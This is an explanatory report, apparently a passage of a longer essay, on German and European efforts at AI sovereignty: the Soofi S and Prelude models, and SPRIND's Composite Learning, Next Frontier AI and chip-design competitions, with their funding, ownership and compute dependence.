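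Soofi S also did well on quality. Droste and colleagues compared it with 15 conventional open models and found that it matched them on average in both languages. It had the best combined scores for programming and beat every European model in the comparison. It also ranked first among the models that disclose their data and methods, ahead of the 70-billion-parameter Swiss model Apertus. This is a strong result for a €20 million project, but the comparison covers open models of moderate size and gives little evidence of how Soofi S would do against the best American systems.

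The word "sovereign" in the title also needs some qualification. The team adopted the architecture of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano unchanged and trained the model with Nvidia's software on Nvidia's chips. Using the same architecture was useful because existing programs could run the finished model from the first day, and the team could measure the effect of its German training data against an otherwise identical model. Nvidia has published the design, so the company can't withdraw it. The dependence on Nvidia's chips is more serious, and developing a language model can't remove it.

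The project is more open than most, and promises to release the weights, the code, the settings and an account of every data source. Jörg Bienert, co-founder of the KI Bundesverband and head of the Center of Sovereign AI, told Ermisch in *AI made in Germany* (2026) that the project publishes the data needed to recreate the model. But the technical report gives only statistics for text under commercial licences, so an outsider could rebuild most of the training mixture, but not all.

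It is unclear whether the public can download the model. According to Soofi's undated home page, *Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models*, tests with industrial partners were under way and the model had not yet been generally released. In *Deutscher KI-Chatbot "Soofi" soll bald an den Start gehen* (29 July 2026), Deutschlandfunk expected a chatbot within weeks. In September, Ermisch described the weights as public, but in October the Science Media Center still wrote of a coming release.

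The larger model had not appeared by then. According to Hintze, SOOFI's funding ran out in the summer of 2026, and the cooperation with Nvidia is meant to keep it going. SOOFI is Germany's main effort to become less dependent on American AI, but it now relies on Nvidia, an American company, for its continuation as well as its chips.

The European counterpart, OpenEuroLLM, includes universities and computing centres from several countries. Its German partners include Fraunhofer IAIS, the Jülich research centre, ellamind and Aleph Alpha. The project is meant to cover all official EU languages and some others. It had a budget of €37.4 million in February 2025.

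Its first model, Prelude 9B, came out in December 2026, according to Inside IT's *Europa lanciert erstes KI-Sprachmodell* (2026). The project trained it on 10 trillion tokens in 35 languages using 1,024 chips of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo, and released the training data along with the weights and code. English text, mathematics and program code make up 80 percent of the data. All the other languages share the remaining fifth, far less than in the older Teuken-7B. So far, Prelude can only continue a text. Turning it into an assistant would take further training and safety work, and the project presents it as a basis for research.

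### Own models or borrowed ones

In mid-June 2026 a US authority blocked access to Claude Fable 5, then the most powerful model of the American company Anthropic. Ermisch reports that companies outside the United States lost access overnight. Bienert described this as a wake-up call. Until then, critics of digital sovereignty could treat a cut-off as a theoretical risk.

There is less agreement about what follows from it. Christian Cyron and Jenia Jitsev of the Helmholtz Association, the German research organisation to which the Jülich centre belongs, want Europe to build its own open frontier models. The cybersecurity research centre ATHENE also wants Germany to join the development of such models. ATHENE's *Cybernation Deutschland KI Roadmap* compares the situation with the arrival of computers some 70 years ago, when Germany failed to become a leading IT nation. ATHENE believes AI is still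 young enough to give Germany a realistic second chance, but that the country has to work on the foundation models themselves, since most applications build on what those models can do.

In June 2026, Jakob Uszkoreit, who co-invented the Transformer design behind most language models, proposed spending about €50 billion on a European model effort. That is 2,500 times SOOFI's funding and well above the whole gigafactory budget. Uszkoreit at least takes the problem seriously. Germany's projects so far have been large enough to produce respectable models, but far too small to produce one that a company would choose over those of the American market leaders.

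A third camp would adapt foreign open-weight models and concentrate on industrial uses. Wachsmann and colleagues found in 2025 that federal offices largely work this way already, and SPRIND's 2023 strategy paper noted that adapting an open model is cheap. Glauner and colleagues supply arguments for putting industry first. Glauner sees Germany's advantages in robotics, automation and chips built into machines, where its companies have valuable data and high standards of reliability. He prefers more efficient models to ever larger ones. He considers capital, entrepreneurship, regulation and energy prices bigger concerns than computing power, and would let insurance companies invest more in start-ups.

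Ommer, whose research group developed the method behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, points out that frontier language models take far more resources than models for other kinds of data, and that spending continues after training. Somebody would have to run a European frontier model for its users year after year, and protect it against attacks once it can act on its own and connect to outside systems.

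The third camp seems to have the better argument if the aim is protection against a sudden cut-off. An office that had downloaded an open model to its own servers would barely have noticed the June decision, whether the model was Chinese, American or German. But a foreign developer can stop publishing new versions, and a downloaded copy soon falls behind. Ermisch adds that users of the Chinese model DeepSeek cannot know what its developers may have censored. European origin does not guarantee unrestricted use, since Fraunhofer released the better version of Teuken for non-commercial use only.

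If the aim is value creation, Laguna's main concern, the answer is less clear. Borrowing a model leaves the expertise abroad. The €20 million for SOOFI gave Germany some expertise of its own, because people there have now trained a model with 30 billion parameters from start to finish. A frontier model could create much more value, but only if customers chose it, and €50 billion is a lot to risk on that when the Commission's own forecast suggests otherwise. SPRIND is betting instead on Next Frontier AI, which looks for approaches beyond today's language models.

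### Training on scattered computers

SPRIND's technical response to scarce computing power is the Composite Learning Challenge, a competition to train AI models on many different computers in different places. Organisations would link the machines they already have instead of building another large centre.

Training a model across distant sites is difficult because the chips must exchange so much data. In ordinary training, thousands of identical chips in one building each process a different portion of the text and calculate how the model's parameters should change. They then combine their results, update the model and start the next step. For Soofi S, a step took a few seconds at most, and each chip had its own 400-gigabit-per-second connection. Over a one-gigabit-per-second line between two cities, sending one copy of the model's parameters would take more than eight minutes, leaving the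 chips idle nearly all the time.

At the competition's first meeting in March 2025, the teams discussed DiLoCo, a Google DeepMind method for training a model across several sites with less frequent communication between them. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a long stretch before the sites exchange what they have learned. In a refined version, they exchange the parameters in portions, so less data has to travel at any one time. According to SPRIND's *Decentralized AI Training as Europe's Answer to the Global Scaling Race* (2025), this greatly reduces the load on the network without making the trained model worse.

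The sites also have to handle chips from different manufacturers and machines that drop out during training. Confidential data, such as that held by hospitals, should stay on site, and only changes to the model should be sent out. In the first stage, SPRIND asked the teams to train models on different hardware across at least three cloud platforms at once. Each team must release a working core of its software as open source, but can sell services and additional features.

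More than 50 teams applied, and 17 presented their ideas in Leipzig. The jury picked seven from Germany, France and Britain, as announced in SPRIND's *Expanding the Boundaries of Decentralized AI Model Training* (2025). SPRIND's *Composite Learning* gives the funding limits for each stage:

| Stage | End | Teams | Limit per team | Limit for all teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 2026 | 7 | €530,000 | €3.71 million |
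| 2 | October 2026 | 4 | €520,000 | €2.08 million |
| 3 | July 2027 | 2 | €600,000 | €1.20 million |

The limits add up to about €7 million before tax, roughly a third of what SOOFI received. On 29 October 2026 the jury chose the two finalists. SymphonyLearn comes from TU Darmstadt, also a SOOFI partner, and CambridgeFlower comes from the University of Cambridge and the company Flower Labs.

SPRIND names the finalists but gives no technical results, such as the size of the largest model a team has trained or how much slower training was than in a single centre. These figures would show whether the approach can replace a large computing centre or only supplement one.

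SPRIND's event programme leans towards supplementing centralised computing. *The European Way*, a session description for its investor event VENTURE SPRIND 2026, accepts that "centralized scale is necessary" but argues that on its own it will come too slowly and cost too much. It proposes Composite Learning as a "second lever" that would connect computers and data in universities, hospitals, companies and public offices. This is milder than the session's full title, which calls the method Europe's "only Way to AI Sovereignty". The description is unsigned, so it should not count as Laguna's opinion. Neither the description nor SPRIND's pages on the competition document any role for the agency in a gigafactory bid.

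The "second lever" can only use computing power that already exists. By the EU's figures, the seven gigafactories would add more computing power than its 19 existing AI centres have together, so even a perfect network of those centres would not replace the gigafactories. Its advantage may lie more in data, since companies that would never send their production records to a shared centre might let a model train on them on their own premises. The session description proposes a German language model trained this way across the car, machinery, chemical and other industries. If the companies agreed to take part, access to data that Google and OpenAI cannot buy would give the model the selling point that SPRIND had found lacking in German language models in 2023.

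## SPRIND's Next Frontier AI programme, 2025 to 2026

On 3 December 2025, SPRIND announced Next Frontier AI, its largest competition, at the EurIPS research conference in Copenhagen. The initiative is planned to last five to seven years and is meant to produce at least three European frontier AI labs. SPRIND's *Leapfrogging Our Way to European Sovereignty in AI* (2025) explains that the agency wants to do this "not by entering the current LLM race" but by working on whatever comes after it. SPRIND had already doubted in 2023 that German companies could win by imitating OpenAI or Google, and it built the competition on that view.

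In 2023 SPRIND had thought sovereignty a weak selling point, but it now warned that Europe would become more dependent unless it trained its own models. SPRIND's *What if the next frontier lab was yours to build?*, an early home page for the programme, argued that Europe gives away both values and power if it relies on models built elsewhere.

The agency's staff make most of the public case for the programme. Jano Costard runs SPRIND's Challenges, and Johannes Otterbach, a physicist who once worked at OpenAI, advises the agency on AI investments and helped start the programme. The press release on the selected teams quotes both but not Laguna.

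### Why skip a generation

Today's leading models need enormous amounts of computing power. SPRIND wrote on an early programme site that anyone who tries to catch up with a European budget loses on cost and speed "by construction". Costard adds that a lab copying what the leaders did five years ago will end up "five years behind".

The next step relies on the idea that technologies often follow an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelling off as their possibilities run out. A successor starts a new curve, usually from a lower point. SPRIND compares today's AI to the combustion engine and the AI it is looking for to the electric drive. Costard says the question of what the next approach looks like "is still open". If so, the data centres and experience that the leaders built up for the current approach should count for less, and a newcomer with a good idea should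 have a chance.

The car comparison is only partly encouraging, because Tesla and several Chinese companies needed billions to overtake established carmakers in electric cars. SPRIND allows for this and expects each winning lab to need about €1 billion after the competition. Its argument therefore supports a narrower claim, that a public agency can afford to *look* for the next approach.

SPRIND does not prescribe a technical approach, but it rules some out. Its slides for a 12 May webinar, *Next Frontier AI Challenge* (2026), exclude copies of established models such as Llama, small efficiency gains, adapting a model to one field, and plans that consist mainly of making models bigger. SOOFI, which adopted an Nvidia design unchanged, would probably not have qualified.

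### From ten teams to three

SPRIND first ran a small round so that promising researchers would not take other jobs before the main competition opened. According to SPRIND's *Next Frontier AI Concepts*, teams could receive up to €200,000 in the first stage and up to €300,000 more in the second. The page lists two second-stage projects, both on world models, which are AI models that predict how an environment will change. One project was about molecular biology.

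Applications for the main competition closed on 1 June 2026, and the shortlisted teams presented their ideas on 24 and 25 June. The funding grows as the number of teams shrinks:

| Stage | End | Teams | Limit per team | Limit for all teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2027 | 10 | €3 million | €30 million |
| 2 | October 2027 | 6 | €8 million | €48 million |
| 3 | July 2028 | 3 | €15.5 million | €46.5 million |

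The funding totals €124.5 million, which SPRIND rounds to €125 million. A team that reaches the end can receive €26.5 million. SPRIND takes no shares in return for any of the funding.

In the first stage, teams have to produce initial evidence that their idea works, such as a technical report or an experimental model. By the end of the second stage, they should have found out whether results improve as the system grows, and discovered "technical secrets" that make the system five to ten times better on relevant measures. The third stage should end with a working prototype, tests with users and clear scaling laws, which describe how much a model improves with more computing power or data. Investors care about scaling laws because they give some idea of how much another €100 million would improve the model.

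SPRIND wants to help each of the three winners raise about €1 billion in autumn 2028. It expects fully grown frontier labs by around 2032.

### The teams and their bets

To enter, a team had to present an approach that promised at least a tenfold gain on one essential measure, such as data efficiency, energy consumption or the ability to keep learning, according to SPRIND (2026). This requirement was less demanding than it sounds, because teams had to promise the gain rather than demonstrate it and could choose a measure that suited them. The leading companies also keep making their own models more efficient, so a tenfold advantage over the models of 2026 could be a small one by 2028.

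A jury of ten chose the teams and will decide who advances. It includes Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge; Philipp Herzig, the chief technology officer of SAP; and Andreas Köpf, a former head of AI at Aleph Alpha. SPRIND calls the jury independent, although Otterbach, who co-leads the programme, is a member.

The jury asks whether a team that executes well and then receives substantial funding could build a lab that "shifts the global frontier". SPRIND's *Meet the jury* explains that teams whose work would be useful but "regional or derivative" do not advance. A reliable German model for tax offices would probably fail this test, even if there were strong demand for it.

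Applications came from more than 30 countries. On 17 July 2026 SPRIND announced ten teams, with three from Germany, two each from Britain, France and Switzerland, and one from Italy. It has named eight of them: Aionic Labs, After Labs, Continuous Intelligence, Feyer, Ontic Labs, Paradigma, UMA and Weight Space Labs. The other two are still working in secret.

Two of the German teams grew out of research in Tübingen. Cyber Valley, the region's AI research network, reports that Ontic Labs is building a foundation model for machines that move in the physical world. The model is meant to learn how objects behave as well as what they look like, so that a robot can predict what will happen when it pushes or lifts them. Feyer wants to use AI to invent industrial hardware. Its system proposes designs and evaluates them with physics simulations, with possible uses in microscopy, chip manufacturing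 and energy.

UMA, in Paris, is developing a humanoid robot called Northstar for factories, warehouses and eventually homes. Its chief executive, Rémi Cadene, who previously worked on Tesla's Optimus robot, was talking to about 50 potential customers (The Next Web, *Ex-Tesla Optimus scientist launches UMA to build Europe’s humanoid robot*). UMA has raised about $40 million from private investors (Hacklabs, *UMA emerges from stealth with Northstar, a Paris-built humanoid for European industry*), more than SPRIND will pay any team over the whole competition.

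One team is still working on LLMs and wants to make them much more efficient with a foundation model trained on the weights of other neural networks instead of on text or images. Judging by its name, this is probably Weight Space Labs. One of the ten teams is a spin-out from the University of St. Gallen, where Damian Borth's research group works on this method.

The method treats the weights of trained networks as data. In TWIML AI's *Why Models Are AI’s Next Training Dataset with Damian Borth* (2026), Borth argues that researchers should do this because training a network is expensive and the finished weights contain much of what the training achieved. A model trained on the weights of many networks could learn which patterns of weights go with which abilities. It could then generate weights for a new network, which would need far less training.

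One difficulty is that the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so two networks can behave identically while their weights look completely different. The abstract of Borth's ICML talk, *Weight Space Learning*, lists this among the main challenges, along with moving from small collections of networks to the large public ones. If the approach works, it could save a lot of money, but it would depend on models that others paid to train, many of them American or Chinese.

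The remaining approaches include AI that works directly on streams of measurements from machines, systems that keep learning from every interaction, and the automation of scientific research. SPRIND has not said which team is working on each. At the end of November, all ten teams were still in the first stage, and the programme's pages showed no technical results.

### Small sums and uncertain billions

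The frontier labs have raised nearly $400 billion between them, according to Radical Ventures' *The rise of the neolab*. This is almost 3,000 times the budget of SPRIND's competition. Other European start-ups have also raised far more than the ten teams. In the months before the selection, AMI Labs in Paris raised over $1 billion, Ineffable Intelligence in London $1.1 billion and Recursive Superintelligence, also in London, $650 million.

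Otterbach replies that the €125 million is "a launchpad, not the endgame". This seems fair for the first stage. Soofi S took about 253,000 chip-hours to train. Even at €4.50 per chip-hour, twice what LEAM had calculated for an older chip, that would cost a little over €1 million. A team with €3 million can therefore test an idea on a model of respectable size, though it will not get many attempts.

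Otterbach also sees the three large rounds as proof that European AI companies can raise billions, though only two of the rounds reached $1 billion. He thinks Europe needs thirty such companies. Funding them at €1 billion each would cost as much as all seven planned gigafactories, and SPRIND's competition would produce at most three.

Even for those three, the money is not secured. The notes to SPRIND's 2025 podcast episode *#117 Mirko Holzer und Johannes Otterbach* described the agency as "committed to raise and spend 3 billion Euros" on three labs, but the early programme site said that SPRIND could not guarantee the rounds and had no obligation to provide or secure specific amounts. In SPRIND's February 2026 interview *This initiative exists to bring Europe back to the table*, Otterbach said that success would mean having investors' commitments in place by autumn 2028. A disclaimer below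 the interview rules out liability if this fails.

SPRIND cannot fill the funding gap itself, because its shares and convertible loans in 2025 came to about €33 million, roughly 1 percent of what three winners would need. It is therefore recruiting investors and large companies as "advocates" while the competition is still running. SPRIND's *The people and institutions building this with us* explains that without investors committed to the large rounds, the programme could produce well-funded young companies "that then stall".

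To qualify, investors must be able to take part in funding rounds of €50 million or more, a twentieth of the planned size. Many of those recruited so far specialise in very young companies. HV Capital, one of the larger funds on the list, manages €2.8 billion, which is less than the three winners are supposed to raise together. Much of the money would probably have to come from industrial groups, public banks or investors outside Europe.

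### Who would own a winner

Successful European AI companies tend to end up with foreign owners. The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition to build Europe’s first frontier AI* cites DeepMind, the Finnish company Silo AI, which the American chipmaker AMD bought, and Aleph Alpha's move towards Cohere. Otterbach wants "European majorities driving their cap tables", meaning that Europeans should hold most of the shares. He also says the funding leaves the teams in control.

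Equity-free funding helps here because founders who have not sold shares to pay for two years of research own more of the company when the large round comes. If investors then value a lab at €3 billion before investing €1 billion, they get a quarter of it, and a European majority can survive, though later rounds could still end it. SPRIND receives no shares in return for its competition money, so it has no vote if an American company makes an offer.

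The contracts offer limited protection. A lab must have its effective headquarters in the EU, the European Free Trade Association (which includes Switzerland), Britain or Israel. Four of the ten teams are British or Swiss, so they fall outside the EU, which the Franco-German definition of sovereignty favours. SPRIND's *FAQ* (2026), which gives the general rules for all Challenges, allows teams to transfer their results to someone else unless public interest or security concerns prevent it. The new owner takes on the same duties.

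One of those duties is to bring the results to market. If a team fails, SPRIND can require it to license the results to others on fair terms, for up to three years after the contract ends. The general rules also let SPRIND demand the results for itself, free of charge. These powers could deter a buyer who wants to shelve a technology, but they wouldn't deter one who wants to use it in California.

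The terms SPRIND has presented do not require an open release, unlike those of Composite Learning. SPRIND expects "technical secrets", and open-source contributions are only one of several ways for a team to show progress. This makes commercial sense because richer companies could easily copy a small lab that published everything. But it departs from the open-source tradition Laguna comes from, and a ministry that rented a winner's closed model would still depend on one supplier.

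SPRIND is just as pragmatic about compute, which teams pay for out of their funding. On its early site, SPRIND promised to buy European "where viable", and Otterbach said that teams could use an American cloud if it was the best option. SPRIND's list of the programme's suppliers, *The companies powering Europe's next frontier teams*, includes several European clouds, but also Microsoft's Azure and Nvidia. Some of the European clouds run on Nvidia chips too, so a winning lab could be European in its ownership, staff and ideas and still depend on American hardware. According to Köpf, SPRIND also negotiates on the teams' behalf with the EU's existing AI computing centres.

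### Who gets there first

SPRIND's plan also assumes that the leading companies will not find the next approach themselves. Jury member Allison Duettmann, who heads the Foresight Institute in San Francisco, describes LLMs in SPRIND's *There's a window of two or three years* as a "black hole" that pulls in talent, money and computing power and crushes the alternatives. If she is right, the leading companies might miss the next approach. She thinks Europe's chance lies in designs "the incumbents have no reason to touch".

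This is plausible for some ideas, but less so for robotics. Cadene learned robotics at Tesla, and another of UMA's founders spent a decade at Google DeepMind, so large American companies have been interested in the field. Private investors have also put a great deal of money into AI research outside the established labs, at AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence and Recursive Superintelligence. SPRIND's teams are competing with these companies as well as with OpenAI.

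The timing is harder because leading models improved quickly in 2026, with little sign that the current S-curve was levelling off. AI now writes most of the code at the top labs and does a growing share of their research. In SPRIND's *We are on the brink of an era*, Köpf expects AI systems to begin speeding up their own development, and takes this as a reason for Europe to act now. The prospect is also worrying, because the companies with the best models and the most chips would benefit first and could also use them to search for new approaches.

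Duettmann thinks Europe has two or three years left in which a new frontier lab could still matter. By that estimate, the period ends in 2028 or 2029, just as SPRIND's winners would be starting to spend their €1 billion. Finding the right idea first may not be enough either, because a competitor can develop it faster. Google researchers invented the Transformer, but OpenAI, then a much smaller organisation, turned it into ChatGPT. The same example shows that a newcomer can beat a much larger company. The best-protected teams are probably those whose progress depends on something other than computing power, such as Feyer's knowledge of optics or data from European factories.

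### A second bet, on chip design

Next Frontier AI does not end the dependence on American chips. SPRIND began to address part of that problem on 23 September 2026 by launching its €40 million competition for AI-assisted chip design with NADI, the Dutch National Agency for Disruptive Innovation. NADI was then a month old and had €500 million from the Dutch government. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Germany and the Netherlands put €40M into using AI to design AI* that SPRIND had advised on NADI's design.

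The competition will fund small teams in two stages over 20 months. Costard calls the planned cut in development time, from years to weeks, an acceleration by "several orders of magnitude". This is slightly overstated, since going from three years to one week is a speedup of about 150 times, just over two orders of magnitude.

The teams can work on chips for training models or for running them. Jelle Prins, a co-founder of NADI, sees an opportunity in chips for running models. He compares using Nvidia's powerful processors to run finished models to "doing your shopping with a truck". When a language model writes an answer, the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory repeatedly, and much of its computing power can sit idle in the meantime. A simpler chip built for this job could use less energy and cost less.

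Stanciuc notes that €40 million will not create a rival to Nvidia. The two agencies are betting that design is the slow step where Europe can gain most. Germany brings research and manufacturing, and the Netherlands brings the industry around ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips. If the 20 months began soon after the announcement, the competition will end around the middle of 2028, shortly before the first Next Frontier AI winners seek their €1 billion. Any new chip would still have to be manufactured, so those labs will almost certainly spend much of their first money on Nvidia chips.
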